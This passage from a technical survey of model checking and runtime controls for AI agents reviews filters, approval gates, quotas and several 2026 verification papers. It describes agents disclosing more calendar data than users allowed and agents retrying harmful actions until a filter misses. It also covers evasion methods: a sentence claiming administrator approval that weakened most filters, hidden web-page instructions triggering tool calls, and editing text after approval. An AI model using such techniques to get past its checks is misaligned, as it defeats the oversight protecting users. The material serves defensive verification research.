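The problem may be rare in good models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such dependence in 80 trials, which puts the rate below about 4% with 95% confidence. An early analysis mistakenly reported a leak because the measuring program counted a word whose phrasing happened to differ between the two conditions.

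Many failures that involve several actions can be identified from a single run. In another experiment by Pandey and colleagues, an agent using Qwen3-30B、in 22 of 60 runs, disclosed more calendar information in total than the user had agreed to. A filter that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose left 20 violations in another 60 runs. A controller that kept a running total left none. The limit on total disclosure is a safety property of single runs, and a model with one counter can express it.

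### How many requirements fit

The 74% reported earlier, from Hong, She and colleagues, is the best available estimate of the share of requirements that symbolic rules can enforce, but it depends heavily on the sample. It comes from three benchmarks that state checkable rules, all for agents with narrow jobs. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without explaining the term.

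Hong and colleagues also ran agents on the same three benchmarks. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, the agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Symbolic checks eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing the number of tasks completed, and sometimes increased it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns what it did wrong and tries a permitted action instead.

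### The claim that agent safety cannot be verified

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue that no method can settle whether an agent is safe. They describe an agent as a language model that asks a computer to run programs, and they count a program as dangerous if it behaves exactly like a known dangerous program p, whatever its code looks like. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no filter can block every program that behaves like p while allowing all others.

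Franco and Gershenson also consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if it finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent does harm requires predicting whether the first program halts. They then take any algorithm that labels agents safe or unsafe and construct an agent that applies the algorithm to itself and does the opposite of what the label predicts.

These proofs are correct, but they rule out only exact answers. A filter can block every dangerous program if it is allowed to block some harmless ones too. In the example with two programs, an over-approximation would include a run in which the first program finishes, so a model checker would report the danger without solving the halting problem. If the first program never finishes, the report is a false alarm. The contrary agent also causes a false alarm if the checker classifies it as unsafe, because the agent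 then does only harmless things.

The argument is mainly against the premise that a filter's verdict can serve as a proxy for harm. If harm depends on everything a program might do, no verdict can match it perfectly. The argument also relies on unlimited time or memory, which a finite model excludes. Franco and Gershenson show that the question is decidable if the agent's context, the values it handles and the running time of its tools are all bounded, and if an algorithm can recognise dangerous requests. Such an agent either stops or returns to an earlier context, so a simulation eventually covers everything it does.

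They add that the limited problem is still PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and may take impractically long to solve. This is the state explosion problem again. Searching any compactly described finite system for a bad state is just as hard in the worst case, but engineers regularly do it for hardware designs.

The paper's discussion of approved tool lists is its most useful part for developers. If the list includes a Python interpreter, the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data while calling only approved tools. A finite model then has to treat every use of the interpreter as possibly harmful. The developer can avoid this by running the interpreter in a sandbox, where other features check the files it changes and the connections it opens instead of analyzing its code. An agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds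 doesn't have this problem, so the paper's title is broader than its proofs support.

### Adding probabilities

The model checkers described so far report whether a bad run is possible, but developers who rely on neural filters usually also want to know how likely one is. A Markov chain is a transition system in which the probability of each step depends only on the current state.

Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful actions, and a blocked agent tries again half the time and otherwise gives up. If x is the probability that a harmful action eventually gets through, then:

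x = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × x

The solution is x ≈ 9.5%, nearly twice the filter's miss rate. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can solve large systems of such equations. It can also combine probabilities with the agent's free choices and compute the worst case over all of them. Here the worst case is an agent that always tries again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter and nothing limits the number of attempts, a harmful action eventually gets through with probability 1.

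*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to predict unsafe situations. Experts choose yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and define which combinations of answers are unsafe. The software counts how often one combination followed another in the recordings. In the household example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps, and 31 of these led to the stove being on, so the chain gives that transition a probability of about 17%. Transitions that the experts consider possible but that never occurred in the recordings get a small probability instead of zero.

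While the agent runs, ProbGuard calculates the probability that it will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, the software can issue a warning, prompt the agent again or stop it. In simulated household tasks, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In driving tests, at a threshold that caused no false alarms, warnings came up to 15.8 seconds before a violation, though typical warnings probably came later.

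ProbGuard is a sensible way to notice risk early, but it can't replace a check of how features combine. A chain learned from an agent with a redactor doesn't describe the same agent after somebody adds an approval gate. Recordings made without a filter can also mislead about how an agent behaves with one. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically as long as nothing is blocked, so no amount of data from unblocked runs can distinguish them. If a filter blocks the first action, however, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

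#### Two filters with related errors

Developers often install a second filter to catch what the first one misses. If each filter misses 5% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of them. If they miss the same actions, the combined miss rate is still 5% and the second filter adds nothing. The combined rate can be anywhere from 0% to 5%, so it can't be calculated from the two individual rates alone.

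Independence is hard to justify for two language models trained on similar data. Ray added one 16-token sentence to malicious instructions, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. The addition clearly raised the miss rate of eight of 11 filters, by 20 to 60 percentage points. The result shows that one trick can weaken most of the filters at once, though it doesn't establish that they missed the same instructions.

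Even a partial overlap has a large effect. Suppose 10% of harmful actions are disguised, and each filter misses half of the disguised actions and none of the others. Each filter still misses 5% of harmful actions. But even if the filters' errors on disguised actions are unrelated, 25% of those actions get past both filters, which is 2.5% of all harmful actions.

The difference matters more when an agent keeps trying. If β is the probability that both filters miss a harmful action, and the agent makes H independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

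| How the filters' errors are related | Both miss one harmful action | At least one gets through in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | 22% |
| Both weakened by the same disguise | 2.5% | 92% |
| Identical | 5% | 99% |

The attempts may not be independent either. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same action will block an exact repetition every time, so the agent would have to vary its proposal. An attacker who knows about the disguise would use it every time, and both filters would then miss a quarter of the attempts. To put a number in the model, a developer should therefore run both filters on the same harmful actions, including disguised ones, and count how often both fail.

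## Published model checks of agent controllers

At least five papers from 2026 report exhaustive searches of agent controllers or workflows. Three of them put all the checks they study into one finite model, so the search could find a feature interaction if the model contained one. None tests the features in more than one order, and almost all the features only evaluate actions. All five are preprints that test their authors' own systems.

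### Antahkarana's separate models

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, a runtime for agents that can revise their own policies. A component called the control ring checks every action and, if it allows the action, issues a single-use token valid only for that action. The software that carries out actions refuses any request without a token. A supervisor can also pause or kill an agent.

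A model of this core has 291 reachable states. Three properties hold in all of them:

- No action runs without a matching, unexpired token.
- Once the supervisor has paused or killed an agent, the agent does nothing in any later time step.
- No token works twice.

The paper's summary table credits the same 291 states with six invariants, but the text reports a search for only these three.

Later releases added memory, tool use, parallel sub-agents and other features, and Soni gives each group of properties its own model. The models of memory and of a tool-using agent have 273 states each. The sub-agent properties use five grids with 148 states in total. The rules for self-improvement have 72 possible inputs, and a rule about where trained components may go has eight cases. For the properties that govern when the system declines to answer, Soni mostly tests sampled inputs instead of searching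 a model.

One group's model can still contain several features. The memory model includes pinning, which protects a record from eviction, and forgetting, which must also delete every record derived from the forgotten fact. These rules could conflict if somebody pins a record and then forgets the fact it was derived from. Both hold in all 273 states, so the model presumably doesn't count forgetting as eviction.

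But no search covers the groups together. The agent model has its own simplified versions of tokens and forgetting, so it can't show what happens when the full memory model runs behind the full control ring. A combined model of the core, the memory and the agent would have at most 291 × 273 × 273 states, or about 22 million, unless joining the three models required new variables. A model checker could search that many, so a joint check looks feasible.

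Soni's main claim is that the core properties survived six further releases, one of which added three capabilities without any new invariant. The evidence is that the core checker passed at each release. However, the core model has 291 states throughout, and rerunning a checker on an unchanged model must give the same result. If a new feature opened a way around the control ring, the checker would find it only after someone added that feature to the model.

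### Touba's guards, approval and quotas

Touba is a programming language for agents. Its developers, Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, model a kernel that decides whether a tool call may start. The kernel has eight guards, which check such things as the caller's authority, the argument types and the access to stored data. It also enforces approval and a limit on calls:

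start(call) requires g₁ ∧ … ∧ g₈ ∧ (¬needs_approval ∨ approved) ∧ active ∧ calls < limit

Lo and colleagues searched 4,608 configurations (2⁸ × 2 × 3 × 3). In each configuration, each of eight guards passes or fails, approval is required or not, and the limits on model requests and on tool calls are each zero, one or two. The searches visited 203,712 states, an average of only 44 per configuration, because each search considers at most two tool calls.

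The kernel lets a tool run only if all eight guards pass and the tool limit is above zero. Only 12 of the 4,608 configurations meet both conditions, so most of the search confirms that the kernel refuses to run a tool. Lo and colleagues also give a handwritten proof by induction that covers any number of calls and any response from the language model, and the search mainly helps catch mistakes in that proof.

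This is a joint check, but the guards can do little to interfere with each other. Each has a fixed value within a configuration, none changes the call, and a single failure stops the call, as under the strictest-verdict rule. Checking approval together with call limits is more informative because both keep state. For example, the search confirms that an approval never lets a call exceed the limit.

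### Authorizing an agent's subgoals

An agent on a long task often sets itself subgoals, and a series of permitted actions can then produce a result the user never approved. In an example from *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an agent is permitted to select an unreviewed software build and to route customers' traffic to the selected build, but it must record a review between the two actions.

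The controller requires evidence that every action a new subgoal could lead to stays within the approved task. It checks again just before each action, because the policy or the situation may have changed. One model covers the creation, delegation and combination of subgoals, policy changes, renewed authorization, actions and completion. It has 419 transitions and 340 reachable states, none of which violates the policy.

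Zhu and Wang check these features jointly, and some of the features keep state, so the search is relevant to feature interactions. But with 419 transitions from 340 states, most states have only one possible next step, so the model contains few of the choices that a real agent would have.

They also compared their controller with simpler ones on 48 pairs of harmless and harmful workflows, which they wrote themselves. A list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 harmful workflows reach a forbidden state. A controller that considered past actions and the whole remaining plan let none reach a forbidden state, but still let 11 finish. Five of these used resources outside the approved scope, five relied on outdated authorization, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence. The complete controller stopped all 48 harmful workflows and let all 48 harmless ones finish.

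### Searching the C code itself

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Secure Formal Raising*, search a program instead of a separate model of it. The program protects an AI system in training. Teachers may change the system's policy and grant permits for tool calls and data exports. Before an action, the program runs whichever of its six checks apply:

- evidence confirms the identity of whoever requests the action
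- that person or system has a suitable role
- a proposed policy change is well formed and comes from a confirmed source
- confidential data isn't going to a public destination
- a valid permit covers the action
- the request refers to the current version of the policy

A test program calls the unchanged C functions in every reachable state, with every combination of inputs within set bounds, such as a maximum of 3 for the clock and 4 for the policy version. The search found 6,262 states and checked 72,329,329 transitions. All six of the program's security invariants held.

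Permits and policy changes could easily interact here. If a teacher granted a permit and it stayed valid after the policy changed, it would authorize an action that the new policy's author never considered. The program therefore cancels the permit after every policy change, and one invariant is that an active permit always belongs to the current policy version. This is the closest any of the five papers comes to the feature interactions in telephones and cars.

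### Workflow graphs, plans and protocols

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks workflows that a developer has laid out as a graph. It extracts these graphs automatically from four agent frameworks and runs six structural checks for problems such as steps with no way forward. It also turns each temporal policy into a small automaton and searches the product of that automaton and the graph.

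Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 test workflows and 15 policies. The tool found structural defects in five workflows, including an e-mail agent that drafted replies to normal-priority messages but never sent them. The largest product had 24 states. The running time given earlier for graphs of 5,000 nodes covers only the structural checks.

A workflow graph shows the order of the steps but not the data that passes between them. If a person approves a message and the workflow then redacts and sends it, every path to the send step includes the approval step. Agentproof's check for human approval would therefore pass, even though the person never saw the final text.

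CaMeLoT checks an agent's plan rather than a developer's workflow. Zhu and Wang call it the closest work to their own because it turns the whole plan into a transition system and checks temporal policies before the agent starts. Its branching-time properties can express that a plan always has some way to finish. CaMeLoT has to repeat the check each time the agent revises its plan, and long plans may be too large to search.

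TraceFix repairs the protocols that several agents use to coordinate their work. Automated repair needs liveness properties as well as safety properties, because it could otherwise satisfy the safety properties by stopping the agents from acting. Neither tool directly tests how the safety features around one agent combine, because the tools work on plans and protocols rather than guardrail stacks.

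### How the five checks compare

| Check | What was modelled | Size of the search | Properties | Features checked together? | Switched on and off, or reordered? | Planted faults | Link to running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antahkarana, core | Control ring, tokens, supervisor | 291 states | 3 | Yes, within the core | No | 3, caught in 4, 5 and 8 steps | Replay of recorded runs |
| Antahkarana, other groups | Memory, tool use, sub-agents, self-improvement and others | 8 to 273 states per group, one group mostly sampled | 26 | Only within a group, at most | No | 37, all caught | Replay described only for the core |
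| Touba kernel | Eight guards, approval, call limits | 4,608 configurations, 203,712 states | Authority, approval, limits, audit | Yes | Approval on and off, limits varied, order fixed | 10, all caught | Separate tests of compiled programs |
| Subgoal authorization | Life cycle of subgoals and actions | 340 states, 419 transitions | Approved task and forbidden states | Yes | Only as planted faults | 13, all caught | Second program replays the runtime's records |
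| Secure Formal Raising | Permits, policy changes, six checks | 6,262 states, about 72 million transitions | 6 | Yes | One check extended in a second version, order fixed | 4, of which 3 caught | The search runs the C code |
| Agentproof | 18 workflow graphs | At most 24 states per policy | 6 structural checks, 15 policies | Each policy separately | No | Defects in the test workflows | Automatic extraction from frameworks |

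None of the joint checks makes the full comparison that the broken-property definition requires, between the base system, each feature alone and the combination. Many of the planted faults remove one check from a complete controller, which shows whether the other checks can make up for its absence but not whether that check would keep its own property if installed alone. The published comparison of two feature orders, Besanson's grid for price and budget corrections, covers single actions rather than runs.

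### Does the model match the code?

A passed check is of little use if the real controller can do something that the model can't. Trace replay is one way to look for such differences. The software records each run as a sequence of events, and another program tests whether the model could produce that sequence. If it couldn't, the model or the code needs correcting.

Soni makes trace replay part of every software build. The model accepted a million artificial traces and rejected one written to bypass the control ring. These results show that the replay program works, but artificial traces are weak evidence about what the runtime does. Replaying real runs gives better evidence, but it covers only the paths those runs took and misses any action that bypasses the log as well as the control ring.

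Zhu and Wang wrote a second program that shares no decision code with their controller. This program reconstructed the subgoals and decisions in all 96 test cases from 867 records. They then altered the records in 2,692 ways, often recomputing the checksums to make the changes harder to detect, and the program rejected every altered version. This is good evidence that the controller and the second program implement the same rules, but less direct evidence about the 340-state model, which is separate code.

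In the finite model of Touba, an approval applies to one prepared tool call with particular arguments. Lo and colleagues explain that in the Touba language, an approval lets a paused program continue, and the kernel's own approval rule is switched off. A program could therefore ask a person to approve a note, change the note and then save it. The finite model's result about approval doesn't cover this case, which is the same failure as a guardrail stack redacting a message after approval.

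Tests of compiled programs support other parts of the match. In one test, the call limit blocks a fourth write and leaves the first three in place. The evaluation also included 1,225 business tasks across five methods, two of which used Touba. The guards refused nothing in the Touba runs, so those tasks provide little evidence about whether the guards work.

Extracting a model automatically avoids copying errors, but the extraction program can misread the code. Agentproof identifies human approval steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the step's name. It would treat a step called `manager_approval` as a call to a language model and report a missing approval, which is only a false alarm. But it would count a step called `humanize_reply` as human approval, so it could miss an unapproved action. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the name test is brittle and plan to use the framework's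 own interruption markers instead.

Drechsler and Plump run the real code, which removes this problem for the code but not for its inputs. Their program relies on other software to report who sent a request and whether data is confidential. If that software labels a confidential file as public, the check on data flows lets the file out, and the search can't detect the mistake. Drechsler and Plump did not test a deployed identity service, a language model or a network tool.

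### Could the checker have failed?

A property can hold vacuously, meaning that the behavior it restricts never occurs in the model. Suppose an engineer models approval and redaction but forgets the step that sends the message. The property "the agent sends only approved text" then holds whether approval or redaction comes first, because the agent never sends anything. The engineer can detect this by checking the claim "the agent never sends a message", which should fail if the model is correct.

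A more general test is to break the model on purpose and confirm that the checker returns a counterexample. Soni argues that a checker that can't fail proves nothing, so he requires this test for every checked invariant and makes the build fail if the checker misses a planted fault. In the core model, the checker found an action without a token in four steps, a reused token in five, and an action after the supervisor had stopped the agent in eight. Requiring planted faults is a good rule for guardrail stacks too.

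When Drechsler and Plump removed the test that a permit has not passed its deadline, no invariant failed. The undetected fault was harmless because a second part of the program cancels expired permits whenever the clock advances, so expired permits still could not be used. When Drechsler and Plump removed both deadline checks, the search found a violation. An undetected fault needs an explanation because, in another system, it could mean that the property is too weak or that the model leaves out something important.

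Touba's invariants require every tool call to have passed all the guards, so the eight of the ten weakened versions that leave out one guard are relatively easy to catch. Catching them shows that the search program works, but not whether eight guards are enough or whether they are the right ones. Lo and colleagues say that this needs a separate review.

The most useful fault to plant in a guardrail stack would be a known interaction between features. A developer could put redaction after approval and see whether the checker returns the four-step counterexample given earlier. None of the five papers reports a test in which every feature works correctly but the features run in the wrong order.

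### Does the property mean what the developer intended?

One of Agentproof's policies is called "deploy approval", and Xavier and colleagues link it to rules requiring approval for changes to software. They write it as:

`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

This requires an approval to follow later if the agent deploys the software. An agent that deploys first and gets approval afterwards therefore satisfies it, but the usual sequence of approval and then deployment doesn't unless somebody approves again after the deployment. The intended rule is probably the one in the table of temporal operators, that no deployment happens before approval: (¬deploy U approve) ∨ G ¬deploy.

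The automaton that Xavier and colleagues show for this kind of formula is even more permissive. It reports a violation only when the first event happens again before the second occurs, so a single deployment without approval would pass.

Planted faults may not reveal a mistake like this, because a checker that followed the formula literally would correctly reject a workflow with no approval step and so appear to work. A better test is to write down a few short runs and decide in advance which ones the property should accept. For this policy, "approve, deploy" should pass, and both "deploy, approve" and "deploy" alone should fail.

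A correct set of properties can also leave out something important. In the system that Drechsler and Plump searched, a student with a valid permit might read a web page containing hidden instructions and make a tool call because of them. The request has the right identity, role and permit, so the program allows it. Security researchers call this a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it.

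All six invariants held anyway, because none of them required a trusted source for tool calls. Drechsler and Plump knew about this problem and separately counted 21,708 transitions in which the program allowed a tool call or export without confirmed evidence about its source. They then added one line of code that requires this evidence. Their search of the new version found no such transitions, and the six original invariants still held. The drawback is that the program allows fewer tool calls. In a separate test of 384 tool-call cases, the number allowed fell from 24 to 6.

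Language models could help translate written requirements into formal ones, but in studies that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the correct meaning. The lower figure is for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Current models are much stronger, and PDDL is a different language from temporal logic, so these percentages don't establish today's error rate for safety properties. They do show that checking a translation's syntax is often not enough.

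Zhu and Wang let a language model propose the formal description of a task, but the description takes effect only after the user or a trusted policy service approves it. This prevents the agent from expanding its own permissions by rewording its goal. The approval step works only if the reviewer understands the formal description, and the "deploy approval" policy shows that even people who build verification tools can get a short formula backwards.
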